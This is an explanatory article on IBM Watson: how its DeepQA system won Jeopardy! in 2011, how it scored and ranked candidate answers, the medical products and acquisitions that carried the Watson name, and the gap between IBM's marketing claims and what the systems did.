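# IBM Watson in medicine: the claims made after Jeopardy! and the products behind them

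## What was Watson, and what was sold under its name?

IBM, the American computer company, used the name Watson for a machine that answered quiz questions and, after 2011, for many different commercial products. The machine became famous in February 2011, when it beat two champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!* IBM almost immediately began using the name in medicine, focusing mainly on cancer care. In 2015 it set up a division called Watson Health, which it sold in 2022.

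The Watson that played Jeopardy! in 2011 was a question-answering system, built as a research project with a single task. IBM later used the name for cancer advisers, an insurer's paperwork tool, DNA analysis and several companies that had been in business for years before IBM bought them. The medical history is hard to follow because IBM's press releases encouraged the impression that one computer had won the quiz show and then been put to use in hospitals.

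### Question answering and the next Deep Blue

Question answering is the branch of computer science that tries to build programs that answer questions asked in ordinary language. A search engine instead takes a few keywords and returns documents, where the reader has to find the answer. Question answering is hardest when it is open-domain, meaning that the question may be about anything.

IBM had a commercial reason to be interested in question answering. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the IBM team's own description of the project, pointed out that keyword search works badly on a company's internal documents, because popularity is a weaker guide to relevance there than on the web and missing a document can matter as much as finding a wrong one. It already listed health care among the fields that might benefit, along with legal compliance and customer support.

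The other reason was publicity. In 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, and IBM Research wanted a challenge that would attract the same scientific and popular interest but be more relevant to IBM's business. Ferrucci's (2010) slides, also titled *Building Watson*, list "The Next Deep Blue" among the project's aims.

Answering quiz clues is a very different problem from playing chess, which has strict rules and a finite set of moves, because a clue may depend on a pun or on a fact it never mentions. In *Building the Watson Team*, Ferrucci (2013) recalled that senior executives had been proposing a machine that could play *Jeopardy!* around the company for several years and that most people thought it impossible. David Ferrucci, who took on the project, ran a feasibility study at the end of 2006 and concluded that it could be done in three to five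 years. The team began with about a dozen scientists and grew to twenty-five. More than two years in, its software still needed about two hours to answer one question.

### The match of February 2011

A *Jeopardy!* board holds thirty clues in six categories. The host reads a clue, worded as a statement, and the first player to press a button may respond in the form of a question. A clue describing a drug for attention deficit disorder, for example, calls for "What is Ritalin?" A correct response adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so players need to judge well how sure they are. After two boards, the players bet on a single final clue before they see it.

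IBM's opponents were the two most successful contestants in the show's history. Ken Jennings had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter had won the most money. They played the Jeopardy! system on 14 January 2011 at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, before an audience of IBM executives and clients. The match combined the scores of two full games and aired over three evenings, from 14 to 16 February.

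Rutter and Watson finished the first evening tied at $5,000. The first game ended on the second evening with Watson at $35,734, Rutter at $10,400 and Jennings at $4,800. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter (Markoff, *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, *New York Times*, 2011). IBM gave the $1 million first prize to charity. Jennings received $300,000 and Rutter $200,000 (Paramount Press Express, *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' The IBM Challenge*, 2011).

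The margin probably overstates how much better the machine was at answering. When its confidence was high, it could press the button within about 10 milliseconds, and in one round it buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues. IBM's researchers acknowledged the advantage, though both human players said it was not necessarily unfair. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out clues that depended on pictures or sound or needed a spoken explanation from the host. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues had written that two games were too few to give a statistically meaningful measure of the system's question answering, partly because large bets can decide a game.

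Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. In the category U.S. Cities, the clue described a city with one airport named for a war hero and another for a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson gave Toronto, followed by five question marks to signal low confidence. It lost only the $947 it had bet.

Another clue, more relevant to what came later, described a sleep disorder that can make people nod off while standing up, and Watson correctly responded with narcolepsy. Markoff was generous in taking this as a sign of facility with medical diagnosis, because the clue supplied the description and asked only for the name. That makes it a factoid question, one whose answer is a short fact that some document states outright. A doctor seeing a tired patient has to work out which facts to ask for, since the tiredness may come from narcolepsy, a new drug or a bad mattress.

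### Clinical decision support and tumor boards

IBM executives told Markoff that they would announce a "physician's assistant" service the day after the broadcast. Doctors could question the service, which was developed with Columbia University and the University of Maryland. Software of this general kind already existed.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or information about a particular patient. Simple programs warn of a clash between two prescribed drugs or remind the clinician that a diabetic patient is due for an eye test. A more ambitious program might take in a patient's age, test results, tumor stage and earlier treatments, and return a list of treatments to consider. The clinician makes the decision and can ignore the advice. Unlike a textbook, the software has to get the patient's facts right as well as the medicine. Many of those facts are in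 notes that doctors typed in a hurry for one another, full of abbreviations. A suggestion that is good medicine in general can still be wrong for someone with failing kidneys.

In cancer care, a group of specialists called a tumor board, or multidisciplinary team, often meets to agree on a patient's treatment. It includes surgeons, oncologists who prescribe drugs, doctors who give radiotherapy, radiologists who read the scans and pathologists who examined the tissue. They meet partly because specialists tend to see a tumor in terms of their own field, so a surgeon and a radiotherapist may favor different treatments for the same patient. The patient's own doctor then takes the recommendation to the patient, who may disagree. These meetings take a lot of expensive time, and a small hospital may not have every specialist on its staff. Mark Kris, one of the doctors who led the IBM work at Memorial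 Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, said that 85 percent of cancer patients are treated outside specialized centers. Their more limited access to specialists was the main medical argument for a cancer adviser that any oncologist could consult.

### One name, several products

The adviser that Kris worked on became the best known of the medical products. In March 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, agreed to build a tool that would use a patient's medical information to give the physician what the hospital called an "individualized recommendation", along with a record of the evidence behind it. They planned to start with lung, breast and prostate cancer. The tool went on the market in February 2013, for lung cancer only, as Interactive Care Insights for Oncology, and IBM later sold it as Watson for Oncology.

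On the same day, IBM and WellPoint, a large American health insurer, announced two tools for utilization management, the process in which insurers decide whether to approve a treatment before paying for it. This was one of the first two commercial uses of Watson in medicine. The software compared a doctor's request with the insurer's policies and clinical guidelines and proposed a response for staff to review. WellPoint's nurses had spent more than 14,700 hours training it, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*.

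The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had its own project, which people often confuse with the New York one. MD Anderson (2013) presented a prototype called the Oncology Expert Advisor after a year's work with IBM. It was to start with leukemia and draw on the center's own doctors and patient records. Lynda Chin, who spoke for the project, stressed that it would go beyond established treatment pathways and automatically match patients to clinical trials. The center later abandoned it. Doctors who used Watson for Oncology were not using the MD Anderson system, so the failure of one project is only indirect evidence about the other.

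The genomics product had still less to do with the quiz show. In March 2014 IBM and the New York Genome Center announced a test of a Watson prototype on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Genome Center partners with IBM's Watson* (2014) reported that IBM's Computational Biology Center had been developing the prototype for a decade, so work on it began before the Jeopardy! project did. The practical problem is to find which of a tumor's many mutations an existing drug might target. More than a dozen cancer institutes signed up a year later for a version called Watson Genomic Analytics, according to the New York Genome Center's *Clinicians Tap Watson to Accelerate DNA Analysis and Inform Personalized Treatment Options* (2015).

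To match a patient to a clinical trial, somebody has to compare the patient's record, line by line, with the trial's rules about who may enter. In September 2014, Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group based in Minnesota, announced a pilot in which Watson would do this comparison, starting with cancer studies.

The products differed in what went into them and in what came out:

| Product | First public date | What went in | What came out |
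|---|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy! system | February 2011 (broadcast) | The text of a clue, plus a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries and other texts | One short answer, with a confidence |
| Watson for Oncology (first sold as Interactive Care Insights for Oncology) | March 2012 (agreement); February 2013 (product) | A patient's medical information; guidelines, published research and the judgment of Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors | Treatment options for that patient, with supporting evidence |
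| WellPoint Interactive Care Reviewer | February 2013 | A doctor's treatment request; the insurer's policies and guidelines | A proposed response for the insurer's staff to review |
| Oncology Expert Advisor (MD Anderson) | October 2013 | MD Anderson's patient records; medical literature and guidelines | Treatment options and matching clinical trials |
| Watson Genomic Analytics (later Watson for Genomics) | March 2014 (prototype); May 2015 | A patient's DNA data | Relevant medical literature and the drugs it mentions |
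| Trial matching (Mayo Clinic) | September 2014 | Patient records and trial entry rules | Trials that might suit the patient |

Reporters had trouble distinguishing the quiz-show computer from the products sold under its name. In an Associated Press story, *IBM, NYC hospital training Watson supercomputer in cancer*, Fitzgerald (2012) described the quiz-show computer as starting a "residency" at Memorial Sloan Kettering. A year later, in *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially*, Fitzgerald (2013) described it as graduating. IBM added to the confusion by calling Watson "cognitive computing", a marketing term it used largely in place of "artificial intelligence". In *What Happened to Watson Health?*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, the healthcare software architect Doug Meil argued that the public never learned exactly what Watson was, and that the label put off technical people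 while leading business people to expect too much.

### The companies IBM bought

In April 2015 IBM gathered its health work into a new division, Watson Health, and promised it at least 2,000 staff. IBM bought two companies to start the division. Explorys, a spin-off from the Cleveland Clinic, held clinical, financial and operational data on 50 million patients, and Phytel sold services that helped medical practices coordinate care. IBM (2015) disclosed neither price. In October IBM bought Merge Healthcare, which made software for medical images, for $1 billion, according to Reuters' *IBM Is Buying Truven to Boost Its Watson Health Unit* (2016).

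The largest purchase was Truven Health Analytics, for $2.6 billion. Truven analyzed insurance claims and other cost and quality data for more than 8,500 clients, including government agencies, employers and hospitals, and had done so in one form or another for over forty years. IBM (2016) expected that with Truven it would hold data on about 300 million people and would have spent more than $4 billion acquiring and building its health business. Merge and Truven account for $3.6 billion of that.

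Most of this money was not spent on teaching Watson medicine, though it is often described that way. According to Communications of the ACM, most of the division's products and customers at the start came from the companies IBM had bought, and those still running on their existing computer systems could not easily have used Watson. A hospital could be a Watson Health customer for years without using anything derived from the Jeopardy! system.

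### Timeline

- **End of 2006:** Ferrucci's group judges a *Jeopardy!* machine feasible within three to five years.
- **2007:** IBM commits itself to the project.
- **14 January 2011:** The Jeopardy! system plays Jennings and Rutter at Yorktown Heights.
- **14–16 February 2011:** The match airs.
- **22 March 2012:** IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering announce their cancer adviser.
- **8 February 2013:** IBM announces the first commercial Watson products, for oncologists and for WellPoint.
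- **18 October 2013:** MD Anderson announces its Oncology Expert Advisor.
- **9 January 2014:** IBM creates a business unit for Watson, with $1 billion behind it.
- **19 March 2014:** IBM and the New York Genome Center announce the genomics prototype.
- **8 September 2014:** Mayo Clinic announces its trial-matching pilot.
- **13 April 2015:** IBM launches Watson Health and announces the purchase of Explorys and Phytel.
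- **5 May 2015:** IBM announces that more than a dozen cancer institutes will use Watson Genomic Analytics.
- **October 2015:** IBM buys Merge Healthcare.
- **18 February 2016:** IBM announces the Truven purchase, which it completes on 8 April.
- **May 2018:** Watson Health lays off staff, with the heaviest cuts at the companies IBM had bought.
- **21 January 2022:** IBM announces the sale of the Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm.

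## How did the Jeopardy! system find its answers?

The Jeopardy! system searched a stored library of text for possible answers to each clue, then measured in dozens of ways how well each one fit. IBM's researchers called this software architecture DeepQA. They settled on it in late 2007, after months of work on methods from the research literature had barely improved their scores. As Ferrucci later described it, they assumed that no single algorithm would ever be good enough. Different researchers could each write a program that was right some of the time, and statistics from old quiz clues would determine how much to trust each one.

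Ferrucci and colleagues relied mainly on ordinary prose to find Watson's answers, because a database of facts could answer few of the clues. One clue that suits a database asks which two states a traveler might be reentering on crossing Florida's northern border. A program can turn that into a query for whatever borders Florida on the north. But the team could answer fewer than 2 percent of clues this way, because the show's writers ask about too many kinds of thing, in too many ways. In a random sample of 20,000 clues, the team counted 2,500 different words for the kind of answer required, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample. Special databases of countries and presidents would not have covered most of the game.

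### Reading the clue

The system could not use the web during play, so the team collected its sources beforehand. They started with encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauruses, news articles and works of literature. A program then expanded the collection by fetching web pages related to these documents, cutting them into passages that made sense on their own and keeping the most informative ones. The team also added existing databases, such as WordNet, which records how English words relate to one another.

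When a clue arrived, the system analyzed its grammar and looked for the "lexical answer type", a word in the clue that names the kind of thing the answer is. For a clue about a chess maneuver invented in the 1500s, the type is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. In about 12 percent of clues, that word is no more specific than "it" or "this", so the system had to infer the type from the rest of the wording.

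Watson also marked the focus, the part of a clue that the answer can replace to make a complete statement. In the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the focus is "He". Replacing "He" with a name turns the clue into a claim that a program can compare with the library.

DeepQA could answer some clues better by splitting them into parts. One clue asked for an archaic term for a mischievous child that can also mean a rogue. A single sentence was unlikely to give both meanings, so DeepQA could treat each half as a separate question and look for an answer common to both, in this case "rapscallion". Other clues had one question inside another. To name the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, the system had to identify the four countries before comparing their positions.

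### Candidate answers

Next, in the primary search, the system sent several versions of the clue to several search engines, some of which returned whole documents and others short passages. It then extracted possible answers from the results. If the search found an encyclopedia article, its title was a natural guess. The system might also take the names of people and places from a passage. DeepQA's designers called these guesses candidate answers, and a typical clue produced several hundred.

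At this point the team cared much more about catching the right answer than about keeping out wrong ones. They tuned the search until the right answer appeared among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. The system could not answer the other 15 percent correctly, because every later step only chose among the candidates the search had found.

Checking several hundred candidates thoroughly would have taken too long, so Watson first gave each a rough score using a few quick tests, such as whether it was likely to be the right type of thing. About 100 candidates then went on to the thorough analysis. Ferrucci and colleagues called this soft filtering, since the rest went straight to the final ranking with their rough scores and could in principle still win.

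For each remaining candidate answer, the system searched again and required the candidate to appear in the results. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course imitated this step on Google with a clue about the planet that shares its name with Mozart's last symphony. A search for Mozart, symphony and Mercury returned about 900,000 results, but only one of the prominent ones had "Mercury" next to "symphony". A search with Jupiter in place of Mercury returned the phrase "Jupiter symphony" more than once, along with mentions of a last symphony.

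### Scoring the evidence

More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rated the evidence that the searches had found. Each scorer rated one aspect of the evidence for a candidate answer, and most were so simple that misleading evidence could make their ratings wrong.

For the pardon clue, the search retrieved several passages, including "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counted the words that the clue and the passage had in common, giving rare words more weight. Another looked for the longest similar stretch of text, such as the date. Both scorers gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, because the sentence contains both names and matches the clue equally well whichever one is the candidate.

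A third scorer compared the logical forms of the clue and the passage. A logical form is a diagram of a sentence in which lines between the words show who did what to whom. The answer had to be the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that person is Nixon, so Nixon got a good score and Ford a lower one.

Other scorers checked places and dates. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the top two candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date scorer could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. The team often added such checks after embarrassing mistakes. For a clue about what ended in 1918 and deserved an exclamation point in a *New York Times* headline, an early version answered "a sentence" instead of World War I. According to Computerwoche, Ferrucci showed a university audience that an early version had answered "How tasty was my little Frenchman"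 to a clue about Louis Pasteur, "the Father of Bacteriology".

Watson used several scorers to check whether a candidate answer was the type of thing the clue asked for, because no single dictionary was reliable. In an example from slides that Ferrucci and colleagues used in 2010, a clue asks for the liquid around a cell's nucleus. The answer is cytoplasm, which the sources describe as a fluid. WordNet does not settle whether a fluid is a liquid, but a program that had processed large amounts of text had found that people call fluids liquids.

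No single scoring method dominated the system's choice of answer. A simple search engine asked which country shares Chile's longest land border favors Bolivia, because the news has often covered a border dispute between the two countries. The Jeopardy! system also gave Bolivia a high score for popularity, but Argentina scored higher overall because it did better on geography, on how closely the passages matched the clue and on the reliability of the sources.

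### From scores to a confidence

By the end of this process the system might hold hundreds of thousands of scores for one clue. Before the final ranking, it had to decide which candidates were the same answer, so that it could combine the evidence for "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", for example. In *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, Gondek, Lally and colleagues described how a mistaken merge could turn a correct response into a wrong one. The system might merge "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and then give the airport as its answer. They reduced this risk by ranking the candidates once before merging and normally keeping whichever name had ranked higher. Merging also helped in one practice game, when the system answered "sword" to a clue about King Arthur and the host asked for something more specific. It could supply "Excalibur" because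 it had merged the two.

DeepQA could also pass evidence between candidate answers that were merely related. In one clue, the answer was the country you can reach by flying into Sunan International Airport. Most texts mention that the airport is in Pyongyang, so Pyongyang had the strongest evidence even though it is a city. DeepQA could detect that Pyongyang is in North Korea, which is the right type of answer, and make Pyongyang's scores available when scoring North Korea.

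The ranking itself used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a set of measurements into a probability. Call a candidate's scores x₁, x₂ and so on. The system multiplied each score by a weight, added the results to a fixed starting value, b₀, and put the total, E, through a formula that always gives a number between 0 and 1:

E = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

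The confidence is 50 percent when E is zero, and it approaches 100 percent as E rises and 0 percent as E falls. The example below applies this to the pardon clue, using only three scorers and invented weights and scores.

| | Invented weight | Nixon's score | Ford's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in common | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Longest similar stretch | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Logical form | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
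| Total E, with a starting value of −5 | | 1.8 | −2.2 |
| Confidence | | 86% | 10% |

Without the logical-form scorer, the two men would have identical scores, so no choice of weights could rank one above the other. The formula calculates each candidate's confidence separately, so the confidences need not add up to 100 percent.

Gondek and colleagues set the system's actual weights by training it on about 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues whose answers they knew. These yielded 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each with 550 numerical features and a label of right or wrong. In the main stages of ranking there were about 94 wrong candidates for every right one. The training program searched for the weights that best separated the right pairs from the wrong ones. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently did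 better.

The full procedure ran in seven phases, which cut the list to 100 candidates and later to five. It used separate weights for puzzles, dates and some other kinds of clue. It also compared each candidate's scores with its rivals' scores. If most candidates are countries, being a country is weak evidence, but it is strong evidence when only one is. A missing score could also be informative, since a date scorer has nothing to measure when a clue contains no date. These refinements raised the share of clues answered correctly by 4.5 percentage points over a single round of logistic regression.

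The weights help explain why the system answered "Toronto" to a clue about an American city. The words "U.S. Cities" appeared only in the category title, and titles are poor guides to the answer. Ferrucci, answering viewers' questions for PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011), gave several past examples, including a clue under "Pennsylvania Cities" that called for anthracite. Training had therefore taught the system to give category titles little weight, which is sensible on average but contributed to the wrong answer here. The system gave Toronto a confidence of 14 percent and Chicago, the correct answer, 11 percent. Ferrucci said that Chicago came first when the clue was reworded to begin "This U.S. city". On an ordinary clue, the system would not have answered with 14 percent confidence, but every player has to answer in the final round.

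### Precision at percent answered

A player who judges well when to answer can beat one who knows more. To measure both knowledge and judgment, the team used precision, the share of attempted clues that the system gets right, and percent answered, the share of clues it attempts. Neither number means much alone, because a player can reach very high precision by attempting only the easiest clues.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrated the value of good confidence estimates with two imaginary systems that would each get 40 of every 100 clues right if they had to answer all of them. One has perfect confidence estimates. If it can choose which 50 clues to answer, it chooses the 40 it gets right and 10 others, for a precision of 80 percent. The other system's confidence estimates are meaningless, so its precision stays at 40 percent however few clues it attempts.

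The team set the system's strategy by simulating millions of games. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, so, ignoring opponents, a player gains on average by answering any clue with a better than even chance of being right. This rule does not always hold near the end of a game. A player with slightly less than half the leader's score may have to gamble on the last clue, while one with slightly more than half may do best not to buzz in.

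The team started with PIQUANT, an IBM question-answering system that four people had developed over six years and that ranked among the better ones in government-sponsored evaluations. They spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 random clues, of which it got 13 percent right.

| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | PIQUANT, adapted for *Jeopardy!* | 13% right over all clues; 47% precision on the 5% it was most confident about |
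| End of 2008 | DeepQA | About 70% precision at 70% answered; 2 hours per clue on one processor |
| October 2009 to March 2010 | DeepQA, in practice games against typical contestants | Won 47 of 73 |
| 2010 | DeepQA | About 85% precision at 70% answered; 3 to 5 seconds per clue on about 2,500 processor cores |
| Fall 2010 | DeepQA, in practice games against tournament-level players | Won 39 of 55 |

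The table's 13 percent and 85 percent are not directly comparable, because the first covers every clue and the second covers only those the system chose to attempt. A comparison the team made with another set of questions suggests that DeepQA was right on a little more than two-thirds of all clues by 2010, which is still about five times PIQUANT's figure. The team acknowledged that PIQUANT would also have improved with more than four weeks' work.

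Much of the progress came from tedious testing. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, each using about 2,000 hours of processor time on average. A single processor would have needed roughly 1,250 years to run them all. The team tested on clues that the system had never seen. Every two weeks they put the whole system together, including a new algorithm only if it had improved the combined result. A method that looked impressive in a published paper might add nothing when combined with fifty others.

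Speed was a separate problem, which buying more processors could largely solve. Two hours of computing divided evenly among 2,500 cores takes just under 3 seconds. The actual times were not much longer because the work splits up well. One processor can check the evidence for Argentina while another checks Bolivia. The machine that played the match had 2,880 cores and answered in 2 to 6 seconds. Ferrucci reported an average of 3 seconds in a talk that the Computing Community Consortium (2011) wrote up. The host takes about that long, on average, to read a clue.

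### The clues that the contest left out

The contest left out two kinds of clue, and Ferrucci and colleagues gave an example of each. The audiovisual clue shows a photograph of a B-52 bomber and asks for its name. For the special-instruction clue, the host explains that each word combines the postal abbreviations of two states, and the contestant has to turn "Vain" into Virginia and Indiana.

Pictures and sound were excluded because the machine could neither see nor hear. Gondek (2010), in *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!*, compared this to the allowance the show makes for contestants with impaired sight or hearing. Ferrucci said the team had considered speech recognition and trained a program on the host's voice. They dropped the idea because errors in hearing would have been hard to tell apart from errors in answering.

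Leaving out the special-instruction clues probably did more to shape what the match tested. A human player can apply a new rule as soon as the host explains it, but a search for evidence would have found nothing useful because nobody has written a document about "Vain" and the postal service. Puzzles with familiar rules stayed in, such as the category "Before and After", where two answers overlap, as in "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead". Puzzles made up only 2 or 3 percent of clues, but they usually filled a whole category, and a player who failed at them could lose the game.

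### Did the machine win on the buzzer?

When the host finishes reading a clue, an operator switches on a light, and only then can players buzz in. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for about a quarter of a second. Good human players anticipate the light by listening to the host's voice. The Jeopardy! system received the text of the clue electronically when it appeared on the board, and a signal when the light came on. The show insisted that it press a real button, an IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011), so engineers built it a mechanical thumb.

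Ken Jennings thought that buzzer speed decided the match. He wrote in Slate that the fastest thumb wins more games between humans than the fastest brain, and that nobody could beat the computer on speed. On his own site, he wrote that the games had been scrupulously fair but that the machine was not yet good enough to beat top players without its buzzer advantage. A short practice match in January 2011 gave his view some support. According to Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity*, the players answered every clue correctly, so the machine's win, with $4,400 to Jennings's $3,400, came down to timing.

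IBM replied in part that humans could be faster on the buzzer. Gondek pointed out that a player who anticipates the light perfectly will beat a machine that can only react to it, and Brad Rutter did win the buzzer a couple of times. Ferrucci made the better argument that speed doesn't help a player who doesn't know the answer. The system first had to become accurate and to compute a reliable confidence score before the light came on. After that, it was playing as champions do, and Ferrucci told viewers to watch how Jennings had dominated the buzzer in 2004.

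*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014), a paper from IBM, estimates how often Watson would win the buzzer when both human opponents also pressed it: about 80 percent of the time against average contestants and 70 percent against the very best. Three equally quick players would each win a third of the time. As a rough calculation, on 100 clues that all three players try to answer, a machine with 85 percent precision would get about 60 right if it won the buzzer 70 times, compared with about 28 if it won 33 times.

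The same researchers estimated from past games that the ten best human players attempt about 85 percent of clues and get more than 91 percent of those right. The machine's published figure was 85 percent precision when answering 70 percent of clues. It had improved somewhat by the time of the match, but the humans very likely still knew more answers. Jennings's claim therefore looks right about question answering. Ferrucci was right that the buzzer is part of *Jeopardy!*, and the machine did not win on buzzer speed alone. In simulations, better betting, choice of clues and timing of risks raised its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, though these skills are of little use in a clinic.

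### What the design takes for granted

IBM had begun adapting DeepQA to medicine and other fields by 2010, so it matters which features of a quiz show its design relied on.

The method assumed that somebody had written the answer down. Every candidate came from a document or a database, and the scorers could only compare a clue with what those sources state. Clues that left out a necessary fact were among the hardest. One described a man who, on hearing that George Mallory's body had been found, told reporters he still thought he was first. The answer, Edmund Hillary, depends on Mount Everest, which the clue never mentions. In the match itself, a clue asked for the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser. The machine answered "leg", but the oddity was that he was missing one. MIT Technology Review reported that Ferrucci blamed the word "oddity", because recognizing what is odd requires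 knowing what is normal. Documents rarely state something as ordinary as a gymnast having two legs.

When a PBS viewer asked about "why" and "how" questions, Ferrucci expected such a system could find good existing explanations and even chain several together. Working out a new explanation might need knowledge that is much harder to learn automatically. He didn't have people write the rules by hand because he thought such programs take too much effort and fail as soon as a question falls outside what the programmers expected.

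DeepQA also assumes that a question has one right answer. Its training data marked each candidate as right or wrong, and it ranked candidates against each other. This suits *Jeopardy!*, where judges have to accept or reject a response within seconds, better than cancer treatment, where two treatments can both be reasonable for the same patient and the choice may depend on which side effects the patient would rather live with. In *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, Murdock and Tesauro recognized part of this problem and suggested that practical tools should offer a short list of answers with evidence for each. They acknowledged that it would be hard to measure whether the evidence was convincing, because that is subjective.

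The weights depended on a large archive of past questions with known answers. Few fields have an archive like that of *Jeopardy!*, which had been on television for more than 25 years. Even so, old clues were an imperfect guide to new ones. When one of the scientists sorted the test clues by date, the system did worse on those written after 2002, when the show had made its clues quirkier. Some kinds of clue, such as translations, were so rare that the team had to start from weights learned on all clues and adjust them. A hospital has plenty of past cases, but its records show what the doctors decided, and usually no one has marked those decisions right or wrong.

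## What did IBM say Watson could do?

IBM said outright that Watson could read and understand enormous amounts of text. It was more careful about medical judgment in its press releases, where it usually said only that it expected a product to help doctors. Its commercials and demonstrations went further, showing Watson chatting with celebrities and quickly solving a case that had taken hospital staff days.

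### The first announcements

In an advertisement the day after the broadcast ended, IBM said it was already exploring ways to apply Watson's skills to the language of health care, finance, law and academia, as Steve Lohr recalled in the *New York Times* in July 2021. IBM also announced that day that it would develop medical products with Nuance, a maker of speech-recognition software. The companies expected the first products within 18 to 24 months, according to InternetNews' *IBM's Watson Goes from Jeopardy to Medicine*. Nuance's chief executive, Paul Ricci, said in the announcement that his company would move from recognizing what a doctor had said to "understanding the intent and providing guidance" (Fierce Healthcare, *IBM to Collaborate with Nuance to Apply IBM's 'Watson' Analytics Technology*). IBM did have medical products on sale within 24 months, though it made them with WellPoint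 and Memorial Sloan Kettering.

In May 2011 IBM demonstrated Watson making a diagnosis. The patient's details appeared one at a time, including blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. Watson's leading suggestion changed from uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, to Behcet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with 73 percent confidence. Lyme disease is named after a town in Connecticut, so the patient's address would have helped a quiz contestant as much as a doctor. In *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions*, Nosowitz concluded from the demonstration that diagnosis "isn't really that much different from answering a trivia question".

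In June 2012, Martin Kohn, chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told health workers at a Minneapolis hospital that the Jeopardy! system could "read and understand 200 million pages of text in three seconds", according to MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012). This is misleading, because the system spent those seconds searching a library that the team had processed beforehand, not reading it.

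IBM, WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering announced the first commercial products in February 2013. In their joint release, they said Watson had taken in two million pages from 42 medical journals and clinical trials, and that it had "the power to sift through 1.5 million patient records" and offer treatment options in seconds. The hospital's doctors had started training it with 1,500 lung cancer cases. The three organizations also cited an estimate that one in five patients receives a wrong or incomplete diagnosis, although neither product made diagnoses. They compared WellPoint's tool, which handled requests for approval, to a medical resident learning on the job.

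The partners were more cautious about the products than about the underlying technology. They "expected" the cancer adviser to assist medical professionals, and a legal notice at the end listed "expect", "may" and "will" among the words that mark a statement as uncertain. But they said without such caution that the technology could "process information similar to the way people think". In October 2013, IBM and MD Anderson likewise used "expected to" five times about what the technology would do for the hospital, then repeated, without qualification, the sentence about how people think.

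### The New York headquarters

When IBM created its Watson business unit in January 2014, chief executive Virginia Rometty called Watson the first system in a new era of computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM invests $1 billion in revolutionary Watson cognitive computing engine* (2014). In the announcement, which appears in CIMdata's *IBM Forms New Watson Group to Meet Growing Demand for Cognitive Innovations* (2014), IBM promised software and apps "that think, improve by learning", without the qualifier "similar to" that it had used earlier.

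The unit's New York headquarters opened that October. In a release, which IBM (2014) also issued in French, Mike Rhodin, one of the unit's senior executives, announced that the future had arrived. In a 2019 *IEEE Spectrum* article, quoted at length in Language Log's *Ouch*, Eliza Strickland described a room there where visitors sat in the dark on swiveling stools, surrounded by curved screens. In a 2014 demonstration, Watson took a strange collection of symptoms and returned a list of possible diagnoses, each with a confidence level and links to medical literature. According to Strickland, Rometty often called transforming medicine with AI the company's "moon shot". MD Anderson already ran a cancer program called Moon Shots, so the hospital's ambitions are easy to mistake for IBM's.

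A photo caption in Fortune (2016) describes another demonstration, held in New York on 27 May 2015. The demonstration used a real case that doctors and nurses had taken six days to diagnose, and had solved only because one nurse had seen the disease before. Watson reached the correct diagnosis within minutes.

A demonstration like this is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis. The answer was already known, somebody had chosen both the case and the symptoms to enter, and one success doesn't show how often the system would miss. The cancer adviser that IBM was selling also did a different job, helping doctors choose a treatment after they had made a diagnosis.

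### Bob Dylan and the other commercials

IBM reached a much larger audience on 5 October 2015, when it ran a commercial with Bob Dylan during *Monday Night Football*. Dylan speaks 21 words in it, according to the Star Tribune's *Tangled up in Big Blue* (2015). A computer voice tells him that it has read all his lyrics, that it can read 800 million pages per second and that his main themes are "time passes and love fades". He suggests they write a song together. The computer starts singing nonsense syllables, and he picks up his guitar and leaves. The commercial ends with the on-screen words "IBM Watson thinks with us to outthink the limits of creativity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tangled Up In Green*.

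The reading speed in the commercial is about twelve times the one Kohn gave in 2012. It is also hard to reconcile with a figure CBS broadcast a year later, that Watson had read 25 million medical papers in about a week. At the commercial's speed, Watson would finish them in a third of a second, assuming an average of ten pages per paper. The figures make sense only if "reading" sometimes means searching text that a computer has already processed and sometimes means processing new text.

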